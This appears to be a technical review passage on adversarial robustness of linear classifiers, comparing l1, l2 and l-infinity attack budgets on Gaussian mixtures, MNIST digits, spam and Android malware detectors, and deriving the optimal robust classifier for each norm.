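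Their experiments also show that the sign attack can add ℓ2 distortion that barely affects the error rate. It changes the border pixels by the full 0.25 even though their weights are almost zero. An attack that used the weights themselves, scaled up and then clipped at 0.25 per pixel, barely changed the border. It caused an error rate of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for the sign attack, with about an eighth less ℓ2 distortion.

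Researchers disagree about whether these perturbed digits still look like the original digits. Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing in the perturbation that an observer would connect with 3s and 7s. When Galloway and colleagues used the weights instead of the signs of the weights, they could see an average 3 in the altered 7s and an average 7 in the altered 3s, and they judged the images ambiguous even to people. Tanay and Griffin likewise describe the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST as visible.

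The test doesn't show whether ℓ∞ attacks are stronger than ℓ2 attacks, even if its numbers are correct, because it includes no ℓ2 attack of a stated size. A change of 0.25 to all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 7, so an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 7 could do at least as much damage to the classifier. But that adversary could also change some digits into real examples of the other class.

### A dispute over fair comparison

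In a 2015 lecture, Goodfellow directly compared the two norms by how well each keeps the adversary from changing an image's true class. An ℓ2 ball of radius 3.96 around an MNIST image can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so it is too large to be a set of harmless changes. Goodfellow found that an ℓ∞ ball of radius 3.96/28, or about 0.14, blocked the earlier attempts to change the class, and he preferred ℓ∞ for that reason. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) objected to this method of comparison in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

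Fawzi and colleagues replied that the choice of radii guaranteed this outcome. With these radii, the ℓ∞ ball lies entirely inside the ℓ2 ball and fills a tiny fraction of it, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. The ℓ2 ball is therefore bound to contain more adversarial images. They added that equal radii would be just as unfair, because the ℓ2 ball would then lie inside the ℓ∞ ball.

They proposed giving the two balls equal volume. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube of volume (2ε)^d. For large d, a Euclidean ball of radius R has a volume of roughly (2πe/d)^(d/2) R^d. Setting the two equal gives

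R = √(2/(πe)) × ε√d ≈ 0.48 ε√d.

An ℓ2 radius of 3.96 then corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.3, twice the value in the lecture. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that ℓ∞ was probably the better choice for MNIST, since even a change of 0.3 may not turn an inked pixel blank.

Fawzi and colleagues did not think this would hold for all images, and used a toy problem to show why. The task is to tell a basketball from a football, and a third picture, of an umbrella, belongs to neither class. The drawings are so pale that no pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two of them. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball therefore contains the football and the umbrella, while the ℓ2 ball of equal volume contains neither. A faint change spread over a large area can alter what a picture shows, and an ℓ∞ bound does not prevent it. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application.

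They objected to the lecture, not to the logistic-regression test, which made no such comparison. Their objection also concerns which changes preserve the true class, while adversarial risk depends on how far an attack can move the score. Volume is a poor guide to how far the score can move, because a cube reaches only ε along each axis but ε√d towards its corners, and a linear classifier is sensitive to changes in only one direction. When the two attack regions have equal volumes, the ℓ∞ attack is about twice as strong as the ℓ2 attack on a classifier with equal weights and about 1.6 times as strong on one with Gaussian weights. The ℓ2 attack is stronger on a classifier that relies on a few pixels.

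### Budgets tied to the data

One can also compare each ball with the data instead of with the other balls. For the Gaussian mixture model, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set ε = ε₀‖μ‖_q, so each adversary can perturb inputs by up to the same fraction ε₀ of the size of the class centre μ, measured in its own norm. They argue that an adversary able to shift inputs by 2μ could flip every label. When the two classes are equally common, a shift of μ is already enough to defeat any classifier, because at ε₀ = 1 the adversary can move both clouds of examples to the same place.

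This convention changes the result of the earlier example with 10,000 equal weights, where adversarial risk ranged from 0.14% under the ℓ1 attack to 50% under the ℓ∞ attack. The size of μ in that example is 300 in ℓ1, 3 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞, so the ℓ1 budget was 1/300 of the size of μ, the ℓ2 budget was a third of it, and the ℓ∞ budget was equal to it. If each budget is instead half the size of μ, the budgets are 150, 1.5 and 0.015. Each attack then lowers the mean margin from 3 to 1.5, and adversarial risk is 6.7% in all three norms, so the differences in risk for this classifier came entirely from the budgets.

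The attacks coincide there because all entries of μ have the same size. With μ = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and weights equal to μ, the mean margin is 8. At ε₀ = 1/2, the ℓ2 attack reduces it by 4, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks each reduce it by 6. Whenever w points along μ, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks are equally strong under this convention, and the ℓ2 attack is never stronger than they are, by Hölder's inequality.

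Researchers can also compare an attack's budget with the size of the inputs, which avoids referring to class centres. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, count an attack as small only if its budget is far below the average size of a data point in the attack norm. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance in each of d coordinates, that average grows like √d in ℓ2 but only like √(log d) in ℓ∞. With 784 coordinates the averages are about 28 and 3.4, so a budget of 1% of the average is about 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.034 in ℓ∞.

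Fawzi and colleagues used real images to decide how large a perturbation could be and still count as harmless. They averaged the ℓ2 distance from each training image to the nearest training image of the other class, and set the limit at a tenth of that average.

The table applies these rules to an input with 784 coordinates. The last three columns give the strength of the ℓ∞ attack divided by that of the ℓ2 attack, so a number below 1 means the ℓ2 attack is stronger.

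| How the budgets match | ℓ2 budget for an ℓ∞ budget of ε | One non-zero weight | Gaussian weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | ε | 1 | 22 | 28 |
| Same fraction of a typical Gaussian input | 8.3ε | 0.12 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Equal volume | 14ε | 0.07 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| ℓ2 ball just large enough to contain the ℓ∞ ball | 28ε | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Same fraction of the class centre μ | ε to 28ε, depending on μ | 0.04 to 1 | 0.80 to 22 | 1 to 28 |

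For Gaussian weights, the ℓ∞ attack can be 22 times as strong as the ℓ2 attack or 20% weaker, even for the same classifier and data.

### Why ℓ2 attacks can come out ahead in high dimensions

The strength of an attack with a fixed budget can change as the number of features grows. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which many features each carry a little information about the number to be predicted. With d features, the best weight for each is 1/√d. As d grows, the squared prediction error without an attack falls like 1/d and the ℓ2 norm of the weights stays at 1, but their ℓ1 norm grows like √d. The squared error under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size therefore grows in proportion to d. In simulations with a related model, whose features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, adding features made the fitted regression more accurate and more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but steadily less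 robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

Theorists who let d go to infinity avoid this by shrinking the budget as d grows. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) set

ε = ε̃ d^(−1/q*),

where ε̃ stays constant. The exponent follows from the dual norm. If a typical weight has size 1, then ‖w‖_q* grows like d^(1/q*), and the two powers of d cancel in the product ε‖w‖_q*. A budget that shrank faster would have no effect in the limit, and one that shrank more slowly would let the adversary flip every label. The ℓ2 budget is then ε̃/√d and the ℓ∞ budget is ε̃/d, so the ℓ2 budget is √d times as large.

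With this scaling, Vilucchio and colleagues found higher adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks at every sample ratio that they plotted. Their formulas explain the difference. When the weights behave like Gaussian draws, the loss of margin in the limit is ε̃ times the standard deviation of the weights, multiplied by a factor that depends on the attack norm:

(E|g|^q*)^(1/q*), where g is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average.

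The factor is 1.17 for q = 1.5, 1 for ℓ2, 0.90 for q = 3, and √(2/π), about 0.80, for ℓ∞. Under this scaling a higher q means a weaker attack, whereas at equal ε it means a stronger one.

The effect on the risk is easy to compute for an ideal classifier, whose weights exactly match the true ones, on data without label noise. The score has a Gaussian distribution, and an attack succeeds whenever the loss of margin exceeds the score's absolute value. At ε̃ = 0.5, the ℓ2 attack succeeds on 38% of examples and the ℓ∞ attack on 31%. The ℓ∞ attack needs a 25% larger budget to reach 38%.

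Vilucchio and colleagues compare the attacks using an ℓ2 budget √d times the ℓ∞ budget, the same pairing that Goodfellow used in the lecture and that Fawzi and colleagues called unfair to ℓ2. With these budgets, the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, so the ℓ2 attack is at least as strong for any classifier and any data. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the gap between the norms as a sign that the geometry of an attack affects vulnerability beyond the difference in budgets. Only the size of the gap is informative, because it depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The gap would disappear if all weights had the same absolute value, and it would be wider for sparse weights.

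The paper is inconsistent about how these classifiers were trained. The plot's caption says the training was non-robust, but the main text says it was robust, and the appendix specifies adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations, with the training budget and the strength of an ℓ2 penalty tuned together to minimise each error. The appendix is the most detailed and agrees with the main text, so the caption is probably wrong. The order of the two attacks is the same either way, because every classifier has at least as much adversarial risk under the larger ball, so the lowest risk that tuning can achieve is also at least as high.

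The factor of 0.80 could depend on the training method. ℓ2 perturbations, an ℓ2 penalty and Gaussian inputs all treat every direction alike, which is why the learned weights resemble Gaussian draws. A method that favours sparse weights would lower the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, so a smaller ℓ2 budget would match a given ℓ∞ budget. No single ratio of budgets makes the attacks equally strong on every classifier. With 784 coordinates and an ℓ2 budget 22 times the ℓ∞ budget, the two attacks are about equal for Gaussian weights. At these budgets, a classifier with equal weights loses more margin to the ℓ∞ attack, and one with a single non-zero weight loses 22 times as much to the ℓ2 attack.

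## Can one classifier be safer against ℓ2 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks?

Yes, for two linear classifiers on a Gaussian mixture, one can be more accurate than the other under every ℓ2 budget but less accurate under all but the smallest ℓ∞ budgets. Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets can't remove this reversal, because the first classifier is more accurate at every ℓ2 budget.

### Robust accuracy in the Gaussian mixture

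Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier still gets right after the worst allowed perturbation, or 1 minus adversarial risk. For the mixture with unit noise and no offset, the earlier formula for adversarial risk therefore gives

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q*) / ‖w‖₂ ).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove this for every q ≥ 1. The result doesn't depend on the class proportions, because a hyperplane through the midpoint between the class centres gives both classes the same accuracy.

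Call the quantity inside Φ the standardised margin. Since Φ is increasing, the classifier with the larger standardised margin is the more accurate one. An attack lowers it by ε‖w‖_q*/‖w‖₂. For ℓ2 this is ε for every classifier, so the ranking never changes. (The gap in accuracy can still widen, because Φ is steeper near the middle than in the tails.)

For ℓ∞ attacks, the ratio of norms is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, so dense weights reduce the margin more. For ℓ1 attacks, it is ‖w‖_∞/‖w‖₂, which falls to 1/√d for equal weights, so dense weights reduce the margin less. If a classifier has only one non-zero weight, its margin shrinks by ε under every norm, so changing the norm at a fixed ε affects only the denser classifiers it is compared with.

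Suppose classifier B starts with the larger standardised margin, s_B against s_A, and also has the larger ratio of norms, r_B against r_A. The order reverses at

ε = (s_B − s_A) / (r_B − r_A).

If B's ratio is equal to A's or smaller, B stays ahead at every budget.

### A worked example

Let d = 100 and μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2), so that the first coordinate gives strong evidence about the class and the other 99 each give weak evidence. Classifier A uses only the first coordinate. Classifier B uses w = μ. Classifier C weights all 100 coordinates equally.

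The vector μ has ℓ2 norm √(4 + 99 × 0.04) = √7.96 = 2.82 and ℓ1 norm 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8. Before any attack, the standardised margins are 2 for A, 2.82 for B and 21.8/10 = 2.18 for C. Each unit of ℓ∞ budget reduces the margin by 1 for A, 21.8/2.82 = 7.73 for B and 10 for C. Each unit of ℓ1 budget reduces it by 1 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.1 for C.

| Attack | Budget ε | A: first coordinate only | B: weights equal to μ | C: equal weights |
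|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 95.5% | 69.3% | 20.6% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 84.1% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 15.9% | 75.6% | 97.0% |

Under ℓ2 attacks, B is more accurate than A at every budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks, B is more accurate only below ε = 0.82/6.73 ≈ 0.12, where both classifiers are right about 97% of the time, and A is more accurate at larger budgets.

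B is vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks because it relies on the 99 weak coordinates. They supply about half of its mean margin (3.96 of 7.96) but 91% of the ℓ1 norm of its weights, so they account for 91% of the margin an ℓ∞ adversary can remove. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduces their mean contribution to zero. A budget of 0.3 makes it negative, so on average they push B toward the wrong class. A ignores these coordinates, so the same budget only lowers the mean of its first coordinate from 2 to 1.7.

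An ℓ1 attack hurts A most. Against both A and B, the worst ℓ1 perturbation of size 1 moves the first coordinate by 1 towards the other class. That halves A's mean margin, but B still has the other 99 coordinates and keeps three quarters of its own. At larger ℓ1 budgets B suffers too, because it also has one weight much larger than the rest. C overtakes it at a budget of about 1.05, although B is the better of the two under every ℓ2 attack and every ℓ∞ attack in this mixture. So B has one rival that can beat it under ℓ∞ and a different one that can beat it under ℓ1. (None of the three need be the best possible classifier for a given norm, which is a separate problem.)

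### When ℓ2 attacks change the ranking too

The fixed ranking under ℓ2 depends on the noise being equally strong in every direction. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula becomes

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_q*) / √(w·Σw) ).

When the noise has covariance Σ, an ℓ2 attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂/√(w·Σw), which is largest for a classifier that relies on directions with little noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, every classifier loses the same amount, ε/σ.

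For example, let one coordinate have class centres at ±2 and noise of standard deviation 1, and let another have centres at ±0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 97.7% of the time, and one that uses only the second is right 99.4% of the time. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.3 reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 95.5% and the second's to 84.1%. The order reverses at ε = 0.125. Each classifier has a single non-zero weight, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks of the same size give identical figures. The reversal is due to the noise, not the choice of norm. Rescaling the coordinates to equalise the noise would not prevent the reversal, because the ℓ2 ball would become an ellipsoid.

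An offset can have a similar effect. Shi and Ding give the ℓ2 formula for two equally common classes when the hyperplane need not pass through the midpoint between them. Write m for w·μ/‖w‖₂ and c for the hyperplane's distance from that midpoint. Under unit noise,

robust accuracy = ½Φ(m + c − ε) + ½Φ(m − c − ε).

A classifier with m = 2 and c = 0 has 97.7% accuracy before an attack, and one with m = 3 and c = 1.5 has 96.7%. At ε = 1.5, the first's accuracy falls to 69.1% and the second's only to 74.9%, because the second still classifies almost all of one class correctly.

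Real data need not be Gaussian. Suppose one classifier gets every example right, with each at distance 1 from its hyperplane, and another gets 95% right, with each at distance 2. The first is better for ℓ2 budgets below 1, and the second is better for budgets between 1 and 2. It is therefore unsurprising if the ranking of two classifiers on real data reverses as the ℓ2 budget changes, and a reversal between norms is good evidence about the weights only if the comparison covers a range of budgets.

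### Can one classifier resist both attacks?

In the worked example, B does well under small budgets in both norms, scoring 98.3% at an ℓ1 budget of 1 and 98.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. At larger budgets, a conflict between the two norms can become unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a model much like the one above. One feature equals the label y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Another d features are Gaussian with unit variance and mean yη, where η shrinks like 1/√d.

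A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its accuracy, p₀, against any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attack of size 1 defeats it. A classifier that adds up the other d features resists ℓ1 attacks whose size grows like √d, but an ℓ∞ attack of size 2η defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, does well against both types of attack. For ℓ1 attacks of size up to 2 and ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 2η, the average of the two adversarial risks is at least 50%, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

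The ℓ1 adversary takes an example labelled +1 and reverses the sign of its first feature, a change of size 2 in the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ∞ adversary takes an example labelled −1 and adds 2η to each of the other features. The two groups of altered examples then have the same distribution: the first feature is typical of −1 and the others are typical of +1. Any answer a classifier gives on such an input is wrong for one of the two labels, so its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the labels exchanged.

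This argument also applies to the mixture with μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2). The ℓ1 adversary needs a budget of 4, to move the first coordinate's centre from 2 to −2, and the ℓ∞ adversary needs 0.4. At those budgets, A classifies 2.3% of points correctly under the ℓ1 attack and 94.5% under the ℓ∞ attack, while B classifies 49.4% and 39.4% correctly. A's average over the two attacks is 48.4% and B's is 44.4%, and no classifier can average more than 50%.

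### ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on handwritten digits

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on linear classifiers for MNIST digits. They trained ten classifiers to tell 1s from 7s, with an accuracy of 99.17% on unaltered images. Then they pruned each one by setting the smallest third of its remaining weights to zero and retraining the rest. They repeated this 16 times, until 99.74% of the weights were zero and only two of the 784 pixels were in use.

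The ℓ∞ results give accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 results instead give the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero.

Pruning raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack until the classifier had too few pixels left. The average ℓ2 distance stayed about the same or fell slightly. The first round of pruning reduced it from 2.010 to 2.001, a drop of half a percent, though this exceeds the variation among the ten classifiers. Linear classifiers for all ten digits, with an accuracy of 92.26% before pruning, followed the same pattern. The dense classifiers were therefore better by the ℓ2 measure and clearly worse under ℓ∞, as with B and A, but their ℓ2 advantage was very small.

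Guo and colleagues had predicted the asymmetry. For two equally common classes with equal accuracy, they show that the average ℓ2 distance is proportional to w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified images of each class. This expression does not favour sparse weights. Their result for ℓ∞ has ‖w‖₁ in the denominator, but it is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The bound can rule out good robustness for a dense classifier but can't guarantee it for a sparse one, so the experiment was needed. The experiment also agrees with Galloway and colleagues' result for an extreme ℓ1 penalty.

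The pattern did not carry over to deep networks. Moderate pruning made them more robust in both norms, and very heavy pruning made them less robust.

### ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on handwritten digits

In the doctoral thesis *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) tested the other pair of norms. The task was to distinguish 9s, representing malicious inputs, from 8s, representing legitimate ones. Russu compared a standard support vector machine, which penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, with one that penalises their largest absolute value. Neither machine has sparse weights. The second penalty pushes the weights towards equal size, so the two machines correspond roughly to B and C.

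Russu measured the detection rate at each budget, which is the share of altered 9s that the classifier still recognised. The threshold was set so that the classifier mistook 1% of the 8s for 9s. On this real data, averaged over five repetitions, the machine with more even weights was much more secure against ℓ1 attacks, while the standard machine was more secure against ℓ2 attacks. The thesis plots the detection rates without stating their values, so the size of the advantage is hard to quote. Russu also tried penalising errors on the two classes unequally, which helped only slightly.

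Demontis and colleagues extended the comparison from two penalties to five by adding the ℓ1 norm, which produces sparse weights; the elastic net, which combines the ℓ1 norm with the squared ℓ2 norm; and their own octagonal penalty, which combines the ℓ1 norm with the largest absolute weight. Russu's thesis gives the five classifiers' scores for one image of a 9 after an attack on each. A negative score means that the classifier labels the image an 8. The attacks could change the image by at most 2,000 grey levels in the ℓ1 norm or 250 in the ℓ2 norm.

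| Penalty on the weights | Score after ℓ1 attack | Score after ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (standard) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Largest absolute weight | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| ℓ1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

Each machine has its own scale, so only the signs can be compared between rows. Four of the five machines resist one attack and fail under the other, and the sparse ℓ1 machine fails under both. These results come from a single image, chosen as an illustration, but for the first two machines they agree with the detection rates over the whole test set.

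### Spam and malware

For spam and malicious files, Demontis and colleagues considered only sparse attacks. Their spam data recorded which of 200 words appeared in each email. Their PDF data counted 114 keywords, each linked to an action the file can perform. They trained each classifier on 500 examples and measured how well it separated the classes at false-alarm rates up to 10% as the attacker changed more features. The classifier that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly on both datasets.

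They also measured how even the weights were, using ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖_∞). The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖_∞ converts an ℓ∞ budget into an equally strong ℓ1 budget, and dividing it by the number of features, d, gives 100% for equal weights. Russu's thesis lists these values and the share of weights that are zero.

| Penalty on the weights | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
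| ℓ2 (standard) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Largest absolute weight | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| ℓ1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

On the PDF data, the octagonal machine resisted the attack better than the standard one, although its weights were less even and more than two thirds of them were zero. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which could add keywords to a file but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Adding a keyword helps the attacker only if its weight counts towards "legitimate", so the size of the other weights is irrelevant, but the evenness measure includes them. The procedure for tuning each machine also explicitly rewarded evenness and zeros, so the comparison was not neutral between sparse and dense weights.

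In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) measured detection rates under attack for Drebin, an Android malware detector that applies a linear support vector machine (SVM) to features such as the permissions an app requests. They used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features, and trained on 30,000 apps in each of ten runs. They compared the standard SVM with one that had fixed bounds on its weights, and with an average of 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the features and apps.

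At a 1% false-alarm rate, the averaged machine detected more than 96% of unaltered malware and the other two slightly less. An attacker who knew the weights then changed the most useful features one by one. The standard machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while the machine with bounded weights took fifteen to fall that far. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though the study calls it an improvement of about ten times. The largest absolute weight determines the most damage a single change can do, and it averaged 2.5 in the standard machine, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in the bounded one.

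*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) extended the idea to five learning algorithms trained on Drebin's features. It measured how evenly each detector's decisions depended on a given app's features, and reports evidence that more even dependence is associated with greater resistance to sparse attacks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new training method made kernel machines more robust on tabular data, but kernel machines have curved decision boundaries, unlike linear classifiers.

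Each Android and spam feature is either present or absent, which also limits what any test on this data could find. Changing k features gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of k and an ℓ2 norm of √k, so an ℓ1 budget of k and an ℓ2 budget of √k allow exactly the same attacks. With budgets matched this way, a classifier that is safer than another against ℓ1 attacks is also safer against ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no change, and a budget of 1 allows every change. The reversal needs features that an adversary can change by degrees, such as pixel brightness.

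## Which classifier is best against each norm when the data distribution is known?

For two equally common Gaussian classes with means ±μ and the same noise distribution, the best classifier against any ℓq attack is linear, and one construction gives its weights for every norm. When the noise is equal in all directions, the weights are μ minus the point of the attack ball nearest to μ. In the earlier example, classifier A beat classifier B at all but the smallest ℓ∞ budgets, and the construction also shows at which budgets A beats every other classifier. The construction assumes that the learner knows μ and the noise distribution exactly, so none of the error comes from estimating them.

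### The distance from μ to the attack ball

Let the noise have covariance matrix Σ, and measure the length of a vector v in noise units, as √(v·Σ⁻¹v). A shift then counts as long if it is large compared with the noise in its direction. With unit noise this is the ordinary Euclidean length. Let z* be the point of the attack ball of radius ε that is nearest to μ in noise units, and let D be its distance from μ. Then

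best robust accuracy = Φ(D), and the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), with no offset, achieve it.

No classifier's accuracy under attack can exceed Φ(D). The adversary can pick one point z of the ball, subtract it from every example labelled +1, and add it to every example labelled −1. The two classes are then centred at μ − z and −(μ − z), with the same noise as before. Even the best classifier for these shifted classes is right only with probability Φ(t), where t is the length of μ − z in noise units. The adversary minimises t by choosing z = z*, which gives Φ(D).

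It remains to check that w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) reaches this level against an adversary who can choose a different perturbation for each example. The ball is convex, so it contains the straight line from z* to any other point z in it. Moving along that line cannot bring the adversary closer to μ, since z* is already the nearest point. This means that w·(z − z*) ≤ 0 for every z in the ball, so z* is the point that maximises w·z, and w·z* = ε‖w‖_q*. In the earlier formula for robust accuracy, the numerator becomes

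w·μ − ε‖w‖_q* = w·(μ − z*) = D²,

and the denominator √(w·Σw) equals D. The robust accuracy is therefore Φ(D²/D) = Φ(D). If μ itself lies in the ball, D is zero and no classifier beats 50%.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this theorem for a wider family of attack sets than the ℓq balls. The set must be closed, convex, symmetric about the origin and "absorbing", which means that any given point lies in a large enough multiple of the set. A box with a different limit for each feature qualifies, but the set of perturbations that change at most k coordinates does not, because it isn't convex. The two classes must also be equally common and have Gaussian noise with the same covariance.

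Their proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another. Two examples from opposite classes are indistinguishable if the adversary can move both to the same point, and any classifier then gets at least one of them wrong. If the adversary can match a share m of one class with indistinguishable partners in the other, every classifier misclassifies at least m/2 of all examples. Bhagoji and colleagues show that some classifier attains this bound when the matching makes m as large as possible. In the Gaussian case, the best matching shifts each class towards the other by z* and pairs the examples that then coincide.

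The matching argument works for any distribution, so in 2019 they also applied it to 2,000 images each of handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. For ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which point an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. The linear classifier of Galloway and colleagues misclassified 59% of 3s and 7s at a budget of only 0.25. The bound covers only the sampled images, but it suggests that most of that error came from the classifier rather than from an ℓ∞ adversary's ability to make 3s and 7s indistinguishable. Linear classifiers are optimal for the Gaussian mixture, but that result does not carry over to real images.

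### Shortening, thresholding and capping

With unit noise, the best weights are w = μ − z*, where z* is the perturbation within the adversary's budget that shrinks μ the most.

For an ℓ2 attack, the nearest point of the ball lies on the straight line from the origin to μ. Subtracting it shortens μ by ε without turning it:

w = μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂).

For every ℓ2 budget ε below ‖μ‖₂, the best weights are a positive multiple of μ. Rescaling the weights doesn't change any prediction, so w = μ is best at all of these budgets, and its robust accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

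The ℓ∞ ball limits each coordinate separately, so the nearest point copies every entry of μ that is within ε of zero and stops at ±ε for the others. The best weights are

w_i = sign(μ_i) × max(|μ_i| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It drops every feature whose class centre is within ε of zero, because the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in that feature. It moves each remaining weight toward zero by ε.

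Against an ℓ1 attack, the adversary gains most by reducing the largest entries of μ. It lowers the largest until it equals the second largest, then lowers both together, and so on until the budget runs out. The result is a cap t on the absolute size of the entries, where t satisfies

Σ max(|μ_i| − t, 0) = ε.

The best weights equal μ with every entry larger than t reduced to t, so the strongest features all get the same weight. No feature is dropped unless the adversary can cancel all of μ.

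The table applies these rules to the earlier mixture with μ = (2, 0.2, …, 0.2) and 100 features.

| Attack | Budget ε | Best weight on the first feature | Best weight on each of the other 99 | Accuracy under the attack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 95.5% | 97.7% |
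| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| ℓ1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 98.5% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 leaves only the first feature useful, so A is the best classifier of any kind at that budget, as it is for all ℓ∞ budgets from 0.2 to 2. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best classifier lies between A and B and is slightly better than both. An ℓ1 budget of 1.8 is just enough to cut the first entry from 2 to 0.2. The best classifier is then C, which has equal weights, and it remains the best at larger ℓ1 budgets.

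The ℓ∞ adversary reduces the distance D fastest at small budgets. As the budget grows from 0 to 0.2, D falls from 2.82 to 1.8 because the adversary weakens all 100 features at once. By then it has erased the 99 weak ones, so a further 0.2 of budget lowers D by only 0.2. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that, in general, an ℓ∞ adversary runs out of features to weaken as its budget grows.

Norms between these three give milder versions of the same effects. For q strictly between 1 and ∞, the point z* must be the worst perturbation for w, which the earlier formula makes proportional to |w_i|^(q*−1). Each weight therefore solves

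|w_i| + λ|w_i|^(q*−1) = |μ_i|,

where λ is a number that depends on the budget and is the same for every feature. If q = 2, both terms on the left are proportional to |w_i| and μ keeps its direction. If q is above 2, the second term matters more for small weights, so the weak features shrink by a larger factor than the strong ones. For ℓ3 the exponent is 1/2. At a budget of about 1.14 in the example, λ is 1 and the best weights are 1 and 0.03, so the first feature outweighs each of the others by 34 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. None of the 99 weights is exactly zero, though, since only ℓ∞ removes features completely. For q below 2 the strong features shrink by the larger factor.

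### Unequal noise

If the noise is independent across features but stronger in some than in others, the ℓ∞ rule barely changes. The learner still thresholds each entry of μ at ε, then divides the result by that feature's noise variance. The variance therefore affects a feature's weight but not whether the classifier uses it. For example, a feature with centres at ±0.2 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 would separate the classes almost perfectly on unperturbed data, yet the best classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 ignores it. Correlated noise is harder because the learner can no longer find the nearest point of the ball one coordinate at a time, but the problem is still convex and standard software can solve it.

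When the noise differs between features, an ℓ2 attack changes which classifier is best. In the earlier example with centres at ±2 and ±0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1 and 0.2, the best weights without an attack are proportional to (2, 12.5) and give 99.93% accuracy. The best weights for an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.3 are about (1.9, 5.4), which rely much less on the second feature. They raise accuracy under that attack from 97.8% to 98.6% and lower accuracy without an attack to 99.85%.

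The direction of w is the same at every budget when the attack ball has the same shape as the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues call this the case of matching norms. The distance the adversary may move an example in each direction is then proportional to the strength of the noise in that direction, and the best robust accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖ − ε), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ in noise units. For example, an ℓ2 ball matches noise that is equal in all directions. Some means also keep the direction of w fixed when the shapes differ. Soft-thresholding leaves the direction of μ unchanged if all its entries have the same absolute value or only one is nonzero.

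### Unbalanced classes

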